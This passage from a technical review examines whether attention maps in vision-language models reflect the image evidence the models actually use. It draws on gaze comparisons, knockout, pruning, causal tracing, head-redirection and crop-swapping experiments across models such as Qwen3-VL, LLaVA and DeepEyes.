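In the table, the average human gaze on the other 199 photographs reached 94% in the Describe task, more than any of the four trained models. This average map is the same central blob for nearly every photograph and contains no information about the one it is scored on. People tend to look towards the middle, and photographers tend to put their subject there. A model whose attention also favours the middle will resemble human gaze even if it has identified nothing in the picture.

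Correcting for centre bias lowered the best LSTM model's score in the Describe task from 89% to 54%. Shared centre bias therefore explains much of the match with human gaze, but the rest must depend on the particular photograph. Centre bias explains little of the match for Molmo, a much larger VLM, which still scored 89% after the correction. That score comes from one of Molmo's 784 heads, which the researchers selected because it matched human gaze best. They checked the choice on photographs they hadn't used to make it, so the score isn't a fluke, but it is little evidence about the other 783 heads or about whether Molmo's answers depend on this one.

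The remaining match can come from the scene itself. Faces, people and sharp edges attract the human eye, and a model can learn to attend to them because captions often mention them or because they are easy to detect. In the Social task, marking the people in each photograph reached 98%, again more than any trained model. Molmo's maps had a correlation of 0.46 with a plain map of edges. A shared response to a face is enough to make a human's map and a model's map agree, even though the human may be looking for a clue to what the person is thinking and the model may have learned only that captions tend to mention people first.

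### Matching the goal of a search

A stricter comparison changes the goal but keeps the picture the same, so the picture alone can't explain a difference in attention. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used 4,887 scenes that people had viewed in two earlier studies. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle, and another ten had looked at it freely to remember it for a test. Zhang gave Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B similar instructions.

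Both models' maps best matched where people looked when the model and the people had the same task. In scenes that contained the target object, Qwen's search map correlated at 0.73 with where people looked while searching, but only 0.15 with where they looked while memorising. Its memorising map fitted people who were memorising better (0.48) than people who were searching (0.35). A fixed centre bias can't produce this crossover, because it would give the same map for both tasks.

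To make these maps, Zhang prompted the models for the coordinates of the places they would examine, collected 20 responses per scene, and turned the first five points of each response into a blurred map. The main result therefore describes the locations the models gave when prompted, not their attention weights.

Zhang also made maps from the attention weights. For the search task, he measured attention from the target word to the image and subtracted attention from the rest of the prompt. He then gave more weight to heads with concentrated attention and blanked out two corners that acted as attention sinks. He used the layers whose maps had best fitted human gaze on 54 other scenes. For the memory task, no broad range of layers fitted, so he used a single layer in each model.

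| Correlation of the model's search map with human gaze | People searching | People memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present, written coordinates | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, object present, attention weights | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemma, object present, attention weights | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, object absent, written coordinates | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, object absent, attention weights | 0.21 | 0.15 |
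| Gemma, object absent, attention weights | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The goal still affects the attention weights, but much less when the object is absent. When the object is present, people look at it and the word for it draws the model's attention to the same patches, so a good match is expected. Scenes without the object are a better test of whether a model shares people's sense of where an object such as a bottle is likely to be. In those scenes, Qwen's attention during search matched the gaze of people who were searching only slightly better than that of people who were memorising.

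Zhang's choice of layers also limits what the attention maps can show. They establish that some layers contain a pattern similar to human search, and that the pattern holds on scenes Zhang didn't use to choose those layers. A default heatmap, averaged over other layers and without the subtraction, might not show the pattern.

People favoured the centre under both goals, while the models' written points favoured it only when the goal was to memorise. This shared centre bias may account for some of the agreement between people and models on memorising, but it can't explain the crossover.

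Zhang cautions that similar behaviour doesn't mean a similar mechanism, and the order in which the models listed places to search supports him. In scenes without the object, that order matched the order of people's fixations hardly better than a shuffled list did. In its written reasoning, Qwen often concluded that there was no bottle and only then listed the places where one might have been, whereas people looked at those places to find out whether there was one. This may explain the weak match, although the written reasoning may not reflect how Qwen actually reached its answer.

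## Experiments that remove image access or image content

To test whether an answer depends on the image, researchers block a model's attention to it, delete image tokens or replace internal states, then compare the answers. The results broadly match attention patterns on when a model uses an image, but match them much less on which patches matter.

### How the interventions work

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to the image. Researchers add minus infinity to the relevant attention scores before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weights zero. Other tokens keep what they have already copied from the image, so knockout tests whether the model needs a particular route from the image to the answer, not whether it needs the image at all.

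Most studies measure the effect as a change in accuracy, which misses any change too small to alter an answer. *Map the Flow* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, uses the probability p of the model's original answer instead:

change = 100 × (p with knockout − p without) / p without

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is −33%, although the model probably still gives the same answer.

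Token dropping deletes image tokens, either from a chosen layer onwards or after the model has written part of its answer. Deleting only some of the tokens, which engineers often do to save computing time, is called token pruning. Deletion removes more than knockout does. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that an image token the text can't attend to may still pass its content to other image tokens, whereas a pruned token can't.

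Causal tracing puts information back instead of taking it away. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, researchers give the model the original image and record its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they give it a noisy or blurred version and record how much the output suffers.
3. In the patched run, they use the corrupted image again but replace one internal state with its clean version.

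If the output recovers, the restored state carried information that matters to it. A related method, patching, does not require corrupted images. Researchers run the model on two intact images that call for different answers and insert states from the second run into the first. If the answer changes to fit the second image, the model was relying on the inserted states.

### Reading the image before the answer begins

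Osaka and colleagues used knockout to find out when Qwen2.5-VL-32B needs access to the image. Their measure is the knockout loss, in percentage points:

knockout loss = accuracy without the knockout − accuracy with it

The researchers asked the model to count coloured shapes in simple drawings and objects in photographs. When they wanted a direct answer, they told the model to give only the number. They then blocked attention to the image from one group of tokens at a time: the question, the markers that open the reply, and the reply itself.

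Blocking the question's tokens reduced accuracy whenever the block started below about layer 44 of 64 on the drawings, or below about layer 24 on the photographs. Blocking either of the other groups caused no observed loss in any layer. The question's tokens evidently held enough information from the image for the model to answer without accessing the image again.

This is a problem for the usual way of drawing attention maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan, for example, take their maps from the last text token before the answer. In Osaka and colleagues' counting tasks, removing all of that token's attention to the image did not make the model less accurate. The model did need earlier tokens' attention to the image, which such a map leaves out. If a model picks up a lung nodule while processing the question, a map taken at the word "Yes" could be spread over the ribs even though the answer is based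 on the nodule.

The attention map may also highlight the right region. Hu and colleagues found that, at least in the middle layers, attention from the answer's tokens is more concentrated on the evidence than attention from the position before them. But the model can attend to the evidence again after extracting the information it needs, so attention to the right region doesn't show that the answer depended on attention at that step.

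### Step-by-step answers

The pattern changes when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Blocking the whole reply from attending to the image then lowered accuracy, by 24 or 28 points on one set of 50 drawings, depending on technical settings. When the model could attend to the image for the first 32 tokens of its reply, the loss was about two thirds of what it was when the block began after the first token. When the block began after 64 tokens, the loss was small. On the photographs, the loss had already faded when the block began after 32 tokens.

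When Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason step by step but forced the model to answer at once, the knockout did no observed harm, so the instruction alone was not enough to cause the loss. Needing the image for longer also doesn't mean using it better, since reasoning in writing didn't make the model more accurate on the photographs.

Osaka and colleagues suspected that the model needs the image until it has the relevant facts in words. They tested this with pairs of questions. The first might ask which quarter of a drawing contains the only red triangle, and the second how many blue objects are in that quarter. The correct answer to the first, "lower right", contains no colours, so it doesn't help with the second. Giving the model a list of every object and its colour eliminated the knockout loss. Neither the same list without colours nor unrelated text of the same length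 reliably eliminated it.

They then timed the knockout according to what the model had already written. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when they cut access to the image just before the model named the first colour it needed, but didn't fall when they waited until the model had stated enough to determine the count.

Suddenly blocking access to the image might simply disrupt the model, so Osaka and colleagues also swapped the stored image states for those of a recoloured drawing with a different correct count. The swap moved the model's answers towards the other drawing's count, but only when it was made before the model had written the colours. Recolouring an object in an irrelevant quarter changed accuracy by only about a point. This is strong evidence of causal use, because the answers followed the content of the image.

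The timed experiments cover only one model and artificial drawings. The model may also have already reached its answer by the time of the later cut, so writing down the colours may not be why it no longer needed the image.

The model also keeps image information outside the words it writes. In another test, Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same first 64 tokens of a reply and then cut its access to the image. Accuracy fell by 6 points, from 87% to 81%, when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 points, from 80% to 66%, when they had not. Because the first 64 tokens were identical, the difference must come from information in the model's internal states or from what it wrote next.

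### Dropping the image partway through

Attention measurements suggest a similar timing. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) measured attention in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters as they wrote out solutions to visual problems. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The highest weight in any head or layer also fell, so the decline wasn't an artefact of averaging.

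They then deleted every image token in all layers after the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's scores in per cent.

| Test | Image kept | Deleted at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | At 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics with diagrams) | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| LogicVista (visual logic) | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| MMStar (mixed questions) | 68.0 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
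| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 73.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Early deletion substantially reduced performance on the first three tests, while late deletion had little effect. The attention measurements had predicted this difference, which supports attention as a guide to what the model uses. But this evidence concerns the total attention on the image at each moment, not how that attention is divided among patches.

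The late deletions are also a weaker test than they seem, because many answers had already ended. Sammani and Deligiannis report the average share of the prompt that each deletion removed, counting an answer as zero if it finished before the deletion or grew longer because of it. On HallusionBench, this share fell from 53.5% at token 50 to 1.3% at token 200, so we can learn almost nothing from an unchanged score there at token 200. On LogicVista, the share was still 18.2% at token 200. If half the answers were still in progress, the overall loss of 1.8 points would mean a loss of about 3.6 points among those answers.

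The largest Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was an exception. It lost 5.6 points on LogicVista when the image was removed at token 200 and 4.0 points at token 300. Some problems may require a model to return to the diagram late in its reasoning, even though its average attention to the image is low by then.

Sammani and Deligiannis ran a similar test across layers. Attention to the image was strongest in the middle layers and weak in the early layers and near the output. Deleting the image tokens from roughly the last five of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers left its WeMath score roughly unchanged at 73.1%, while deleting them from the last 15 lowered it to 52.1%. The experiment can't show whether the early layers matter, because it always deletes the tokens from a given layer through to the last and so never removes the early layers' access alone.

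Deletion can also change how a model behaves. Removing the image from the last 15 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B increased its average answer length on HallusionBench from 109 to 268 tokens and lowered its score from 74.6% to 68.0%. The result may therefore partly reflect how the model responds to the disruption, as well as the loss of image information.

### Backup pathways

A knockout can have no effect even when the model normally uses the blocked route. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that a model can switch to another route from image to answer when researchers block the one it normally uses. On the direct route, information passes from the image tokens straight to the last token before the answer. On the text-mediated route, it passes first to the question's tokens and then to the last token.

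To see which route a model normally uses, they gave the two routes conflicting information. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two photographs with the same question but different answers, then reran it on the first photograph with the question's internal states taken from the second. The image tokens now carried information supporting the first photograph's answer, while the question's tokens supported the second's. The table compares the results with those from two knockouts.

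| Task on photographs | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Accuracy change when the last token can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when the question can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Saying how two objects are placed | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Saying where one object is | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

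When the model named objects, its answers nearly always followed the image tokens, so it was using the direct route. But blocking that route didn't lower accuracy. This task had only 61 pairs of photographs, but all 200 pairs of artificial images gave the same result.

Salazar and colleagues attribute this to a backup copy of the visual information in the question's tokens. The model normally ignores this copy when it names objects. When the researchers replaced the photograph with noise and supplied only the question's states from the original run, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly.

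Knockout therefore tests whether a route is necessary, while patching between intact images tests whether the model uses it. In Osaka and colleagues' results for direct answers, the model didn't need the reply's tokens to have access to the image, but it may still have used that access when it was available.

The best place to draw an attention map depends on the question. The last token before the answer seems a reasonable choice for naming an object, and Kim and colleagues' results on the same kind of task support this choice. But when the question is about the position of one object relative to another, a map from that token misses most of the reading from the image that affects the answer. The wording of the task can also change which tokens matter. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question's tokens began to influence object naming too.

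These results cover three tasks with one-word answers. The knockouts also left some special tokens in the prompt unblocked, and visual information might have passed through them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) found a leak of this kind. When the researchers stopped a model's answer from attending to the question, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%, because punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer had already copied the question's content and passed it on. Longer conversations contain even more tokens that can pass on information. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) found that the tokens of earlier questions about a scene pass on visual context that helps the model find the target of a later question.

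### Tracing the effect of single patches

The experiments so far remove the whole image at once, so they can't test whether the bright part of a map matters more than the rest. Causal tracing can, because it measures the effect of one token at a time. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar, Bhatt and Singh traced the effects of individual tokens in vision encoders. They started with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and defined a token's causal effect as

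Γ = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the clean image scores 0.30, the corrupted image scores 0.10, and restoring one token raises the score to 0.15, then Γ is 0.25, meaning that restoring this token reverses a quarter of the drop in score caused by the corruption.

The study compared each token's effect with its patch's overlap with a box around the object described in the text. Across 100 samples from CLIP, the correlation was close to zero (0.062). In repeated tests of five larger VLMs, the average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. A lack of influential tokens doesn't explain these low correlations, because in Qwen-2.5 the most influential tokens recovered about half of the lost output after one kind of corruption and 80% after another.

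The measure of overlap may explain part of the low correlation. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together. If the box covers 64 patches, a patch completely inside it scores only 1/64, or 0.016. If the box covers two patches, each of them scores 0.5. The score therefore depends heavily on the size of the object. This matters little within one image, since all the patches fully inside the box get the same score, but it distorts a correlation that combines images with boxes of different sizes.

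One example is meant to show that a token can influence the output without lying on the target. The token has a causal effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 with the target's box. However, a patch completely inside a box 20 times its size would have almost exactly that overlap, so this token could well lie on the target. This objection doesn't apply to several other influential tokens, which had no overlap at all. Measuring what fraction of each patch lies inside the box would show which tokens lie on the target.

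Even a better measure would be hard to interpret, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Restoring the token for a background patch may also restore information about the object's appearance, even if that patch shows only grass.

The study also compares causal effect only with location, not with attention. An attention map could peak on exactly the tokens with the largest effects and still miss the box. The low correlation therefore casts doubt on whether a box shows which tokens matter, but it isn't evidence against attention as a guide to influence. Kim and colleagues did compare attention with influence, and the two agreed fairly well for individual image tokens.

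#### Unnatural inputs

The results depend on how the image is corrupted. In LLaVA-1.5, the largest causal effect averaged 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur. Such images are rare in training data, so they may produce unusual internal states, and restoring one token may reveal more about how the model handles noise than about how it handles photographs.

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tried to avoid this by editing only what the question was about. For a question about a red car, software outlined the car and repainted it green. They discarded about 10% of the edits because the change had failed or had spread beyond the target. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one, then restored the model's internal states layer by layer. In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, information about objects mattered most in roughly layers 5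 to 10, and information about attributes and relationships in layers 9 to 15. Xiong and colleagues' edited X-rays follow the same principle.

Wang and colleagues used realistic edits, which make their result easier to interpret. However, they kept only the answers that changed, so they studied only cases in which the model did use the edited content. Their layer-by-layer results describe how the model uses that content but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

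### Token pruning as a removal test

Research on pruning includes many more removal experiments. Image tokens take up much of a model's computing time, so engineers look for ones they can delete without harming performance. Many of their methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention. If attention identifies the evidence a model uses, these methods should work better than keeping the same number of tokens at random. Mann and colleagues did not include a random comparison when they masked the most attended patches.

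Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They ranked the 576 image tokens by the attention they received from the last text token and pruned tokens after the second layer. The table shows how much of the full model's performance remained, averaged over eight tests.

| Tokens kept | 144 of 576 | 64 of 576 |
|---|---|---|
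| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Most attended within each part of the image | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Most attended overall | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Least attended overall | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Attention carried information, since the most attended tokens were far more useful than the least attended, but a random selection was better than either. One reason is that this attention favours tokens late in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image, regardless of what is there. Spreading the selection across the image removed part of the disadvantage. In *S²Prune* (2026), a fixed grid of 64 tokens, chosen without using the image's content, beat random selection on four of five tests.

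Attention-based selection compares better with random selection on tests that depend on a specific detail. On questions about text in photographs, the model scored 53.6% when it kept the 144 most attended tokens and 51.7% when it kept 144 random ones. On a test of whether an image contained a particular object, SparseVLM, which uses attention from selected words of the question to choose tokens, scored 81.3% with a single image, compared with 75.2% for random tokens and 86.5% without pruning.

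#### Early and middle layers

Ranking tokens after the second layer puts attention at a disadvantage, because sinks dominate the early layers and the question has had little influence by then. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, found that attention from text to image becomes a better guide around the middle of the language model. They kept extra tokens until the middle layers, then used attention there to make the final selection. When they pruned 90% of the tokens, their method recovered an average of 16.8 percentage points more of the original performance than the best competing methods across three models and eight tests.

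*Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes a method that predicts middle-layer attention so that the model can discard visual tokens sooner. Keeping the 128 tokens with the highest predicted attention preserved 98.0% of performance, and keeping 32 preserved 94.2%. This fits Fan and colleagues' results from blocking image tokens in the middle layers.

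In still later layers, it no longer matters which image tokens are kept. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured a token's information at a given layer by deleting every other image token and comparing the probability of the correct answer with and without the remaining token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on a test of general questions, these values differed widely among tokens in the first seven layers and were close to zero for all of them by layer 16. Deleting all the image tokens beyond that layer caused no loss. Questions about text in images, and stronger models, needed the image tokens in deeper layers. An attention map from a layer where the model no longer needs the image tokens still shows weights on them, and it can look sharp.

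Wu and colleagues' measure evaluates each token alone, so it will miss two tokens that are useful only together, such as the two halves of a digit. They also report that deleting the 75% of tokens with the least information at layer 10 improved the model's score on the general test by 27.8%. But they ranked the tokens by how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer in advance.

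#### Redundancy

Attention scores each token separately, but how useful a token is depends on which others are kept. If ten neighbouring patches show the same piece of sky, all ten can get a similar score even though one would be enough. In *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore picked a few tokens as reference points and kept the tokens least similar to them. With 64 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 93.7% of its performance using this method, compared with 77.3% when it kept the most attended tokens. With the same proportion pruned, the gap was smaller in the newer Qwen2-VL-7B (87.5% and 84.0%), perhaps because that model merges neighbouring patches and so has fewer duplicates to remove.

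Two versions of their method, which differed only in how they picked the reference points, both worked well, although the sets of tokens they kept overlapped by less than half on average. An image can therefore contain several sets of tokens that are each sufficient for an answer. Deleting one set may then change nothing, even if the model relied on it in the original run, because the model can use another set instead.

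A random quarter of the tokens is usually enough for these tests, because most of the questions concern things that cover many patches, and the encoder has already spread information about them around the image. The success of random pruning therefore doesn't show that models ignore the tokens they attend to. When Wen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to draw a box around a named object, which requires precise positions, every pruning method failed badly. With 78% of the tokens removed, keeping a random selection preserved 23% of the original performance, and keeping the most attended tokens preserved 19%.

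*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) compared pruning methods across models and tasks and found that no selection rule was best on all of them, and that random selection was competitive. *RI-Prune* (2026) reports that FastV, the attention-based method that Wen and colleagues tested, was only slightly better than random selection on questions about several images at once.

All these rules discard useful tokens. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) searched directly for subsets of tokens that kept performance high. With a fifth of the tokens, these subsets preserved 92.8% of performance, compared with 83.5% for the strongest pruning method. The search may have benefited from overlap between its questions and the test questions. Each subset also had to work for every question about its image, so even a nearly perfect one wouldn't show which patches the model used for a particular answer.

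## Experiments that redirect a model's attention

Researchers can redirect a model's attention to a different part of the image, rather than removing its access to the image. If attention decides what the model describes, the answer should change to fit the new region. This happens in several recent models, provided the researchers pick the right attention heads, and it is the strongest evidence so far that some attention shows what a model uses.

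### Heads that follow the description

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for attention heads that attend to whatever the model is describing. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and comic strips of six panels in a row. A question about the fourth panel, for example, clearly refers to one region of the strip.

They asked about each panel in turn and recorded where every head's attention went from the last token of the prompt. Each head then got a gaze score:

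gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + A₃₃ + A₄₄ + A₅₅ + A₆₆) / 6

Here A₁₁ is the share of the head's attention that falls on panel 1 when the question is about panel 1, averaged over 500 strips. The other terms are defined the same way. A head that always puts half its attention on the panel the question is about scores 0.5. A head that puts 60% on the first panel regardless of the question scores 0.1, although its map would look just as sharp. Each share is a fraction of the head's total attention, including attention to text, so a head that attends mostly to text also scores low.

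Most heads scored 0.05 or less. Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. These are mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about a particular panel, the gaze heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text, and it moved in reverse when the model described the strip in reverse. In this test, the researchers weighted attention by the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed.

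### Pointing the heads at another panel

To test whether the gaze heads affect the description or only follow it, Gandikota and Bau changed the heads' attention scores before the softmax. They added a large number to the scores for one panel and subtracted it from the scores for the other five. They then asked the model for the main event in the comic strip, without naming a panel. They gave the strip and the answer to a separate language model, which picked the panel that best fit the answer.

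On 500 new strips, with each panel as the target in turn, the answer fitted the target panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. For one strip, the unmodified model answered that a dog goes on a camping adventure. When the gaze heads were directed at the fourth panel, it described a dog chasing butterflies, and when they were directed at the sixth, it described a campfire.

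The same change to 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. However, random heads from the lower half of the gaze-score ranking reached 38.6%, so heads outside the chosen set can also have some influence. The higher figure may be because that pool includes many heads in early layers, whose output feeds into later heads.

Redirecting all 1,152 heads broke the output and gave 0.9%. This is weaker evidence that the gaze heads are special than it may seem, because a large enough boost to one panel also takes nearly all of a head's attention away from the text. With every head redirected, the model can hardly attend to the question or the text it has already generated.

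The effect peaked when 100 attention heads were redirected. Redirecting five gave 36%, and redirecting 200 gave 73%. With four other wordings of the question, the lowest result was 64.7%. A much gentler boost worked almost as well as the strongest one (79.8%).

Gandikota and Bau also moved the target while the model was writing, switching to a new panel every 50 tokens in a scrambled order. The model usually finished its sentence and then began to describe the new panel. It kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, even though the numbers no longer matched the order of the panels in the strip. The order in which it described the panels correlated at 0.87 with the order the researchers had set. A second evaluation, in which the judge didn't know that order, gave a correlation of 0.59, and 71% of the segments matched their target.

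In this test, the researchers changed attention only while the model was writing, so the model must have been using the image as it wrote. In Osaka and colleagues' counting tasks, by contrast, the model no longer needed the image once it began a direct answer. A long description needs new visual content in every sentence, so a map of attention during the answer is more likely to be informative for descriptions than for one-word answers.

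### Photographs and other models

The attention heads that Gandikota and Bau found with comics also worked on photographs. When the researchers pointed these heads at a labelled object and asked what the main object was in "this part of the image", the model named it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when they pointed random heads at it. The rate was 80.3% for large objects and 61.7% for small ones. But they left out objects with boxes of less than 750 pixels, which excluded about four fifths of the small objects, so the result may not extend to targets as small as a lung nodule.

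The method worked in all four sizes of Qwen3-VL that Gandikota and Bau tested, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, with peaks between 69% and 83%. It also worked in Ovis1.5 (69%), Qwen2-VL (66%) and InternVL3.5 (63%). It was much weaker in LLaVA-1.5 (39%) and LLaVA-NeXT (35%, compared with 27% for random heads), and it failed in Bunny-3B (8%). They conclude that the last three models have no comparable set of heads.

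They suspect the difference comes from training. The makers of the successful models trained the vision encoder together with the language model, while the makers of the other three kept the encoder fixed. Ovis and Bunny use the same type of encoder, trained further in one and fixed in the other. The models also differ in image resolution and language model, so only a controlled experiment could confirm this hypothesis.

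Many of the studies of sinks, sharpness and token pruning used LLaVA-1.5, so their negative results about attention may not apply to newer models that do have gaze heads. A positive result from Qwen3-VL may not apply to LLaVA either.

### Why the choice of heads matters

Other researchers have selected heads by how they attend to a single image. Image heads give the image much more attention than other heads in the same layer do. Localization heads give the image a lot of attention and concentrate that attention on a small area. Gandikota and Bau redirected each kind in the same way and measured how often the answer matched the target panel.

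| Number of heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |

The top ten gaze heads include none of the top ten image heads and only one of the top ten localization heads. The overlap is larger among the top 100, where 43 gaze heads are also image heads and 26 are also localization heads, compared with about nine expected by chance. This overlap may be why the other two methods partly catch up at 100 heads.

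The comparison somewhat favours gaze heads, because the researchers both chose and tested them on six-panel strips. They didn't compare the three kinds of head on photographs. Still, the differences at ten heads are large and fit Kim and colleagues' finding that a head's contribution is unrelated to how much attention it gives the image.

Whether an attention map is informative therefore depends on which heads it comes from. A default map averages over all the heads, which can hide the few that attend to the part of the image the question is about. Choosing the heads with the brightest or sharpest maps is unreliable, because a head that always highlights the same corner can look as convincing as one whose attention shifts with the question. Telling them apart requires asking about several parts of the image and checking which heads' attention moves accordingly.

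### From forced attention to ordinary answers

Redirecting the gaze heads shows that what they read can determine an answer, but not that it does so without intervention. Salazar and colleagues' model, for example, could name most objects from a copy of the visual information that it normally ignored.

Each of the 100 heads is also forced to attend almost entirely to one panel, which is unusual because in an ordinary run it divides its attention between image and text. And the questions didn't specify which part of the image to describe, so redirection only had to resolve that ambiguity. A harder test would be to ask about the third panel while directing the heads to the fifth.

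Gandikota and Bau did not disable the gaze heads, so we don't know whether the model could describe a panel without them. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang ran this kind of test by replacing one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. Some heads made the correct answer more likely, and others made it less likely. Strengthening the first group and weakening the second improved accuracy on three sets of questions. The replacement test measures what a head contributes to ordinary answers, although other heads may compensate for the one replaced.

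Even without that test, gaze heads probably matter for ordinary descriptions. They follow the text in both directions without any intervention, and redirecting their attention changes the text. Neither result is enough alone, because the first could be a side effect and the second could come from the artificial state the intervention creates. The case is weaker for questions that require a judgment. If a model has to say whether a heart is enlarged, gaze heads may determine where in the image it reads from, but other parts of the model still have to decide what counts as enlarged.

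### Cropping where attention points

Researchers can also use attention to choose what to show a model next. The re-look, for example, shows a model a close-up while it reasons. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues earlier used a simpler version to help models with small details.

They first showed that small text made questions harder to answer. LLaVA-1.5 scored 39% when the text containing the answer covered less than 0.5% of the image, compared with 51% when it covered at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the small text, taken from a box drawn by people, raised the score from 39% to 70%. The model's attention was concentrated on the right region to about the same degree whether it answered correctly or not. They concluded that the models could usually find small text but couldn't read it.

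The method slides windows of several sizes over the model's attention map and selects one with much more attention than the positions next to it. It then enlarges that part of the image and gives it to the model along with the original. LLaVA-1.5's score on the text questions rose from 47.8% to 55.2%. Crops chosen by three general-purpose vision models helped less, raising the score to 49.4% at most.

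On the large images of V\*, the score rose from 42.4% to 62.3%, but most of this gain required splitting each image into blocks and computing a separate map for each. With a single map of the whole image, the score was only 47.6%. Shrinking a large image to fit the model can erase a small target, which then can't be located from the attention map. The method also did little for questions about counting or relations between objects, because it enlarges only one region.

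*ConFoThinking* (2026) reports that attention-guided crops can be unstable because attention varies between layers and spreads out when the question is long. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) tries to improve the attention map by using only heads with concentrated attention and a strong estimated effect on the prediction. *LookWise* (2026) warns that a forced crop of a simple image can add irrelevant detail and lead the model to a wrong answer.

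The improved answers show that attention often locates useful evidence, but not that the model used that evidence the first time. The same is true of the re-look and Liu and colleagues' highlighting method.

### Models that choose their own crops

Some reasoning models decide when to zoom in. The model writes the coordinates of a region, software returns an enlarged crop, and the model continues its reasoning with the crop in view. A reviewer can see each crop in the transcript, so the crops seem like better evidence than a heatmap. Researchers can also test whether a crop affects the answer by swapping it for something else, without changing the model's internals.

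Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops of two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, with crops of the wrong region. Accuracy on V\* fell by 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Neither drop was statistically significant. Inserting mistakes into the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points.

However, they kept the written reasoning unchanged when they replaced the crops. If the model had looked at the real crop and written that the glove was blue, it could still read "blue" in its own text after the crop was replaced. The small drop could therefore mean that the model had already put the evidence into words, as in Osaka and colleagues' experiments.

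Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, also found that DeepEyes hardly depended on its crops. It scored 85.9% on V\* with its own crops, 85.4% with random noise in their place and 87.5% with crops of the correct region. It often named the answer before it cropped, which they call "answer first, crop later". They attribute this to its training, in which the full image was as detailed as the crops, so cropping gave the model no new information.

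#### Swapping crops during the reasoning

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the problem of leftover text. Each time the model asked for a crop, they returned one of the same shape from a random place in the image, so the model never saw the real crop and couldn't write about it. The table gives accuracy on V\* for the six open models they tested. The last column shows the results when they made models answer after reaching the limit of 12 crops.

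| Model | No cropping | Own crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes made one crop per question on average, and swapping the crop's content made no difference to its accuracy. Thyme's result is less informative because the model averaged only 0.1 crops per question, which left few to swap.

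The large drops in the last three models overstate how much they normally rely on their crops. These models often identified the crop as wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the limit without answering. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer, Qwen3-VL-8B recovered to 73.0%. This is still below its score without any cropping, so the random crops must have done harm beyond withholding evidence. Without a forced answer, a black image did less damage than a random crop (61.8% against 30.4%), perhaps because the failure was easier to detect and the model could then go back to the original image.

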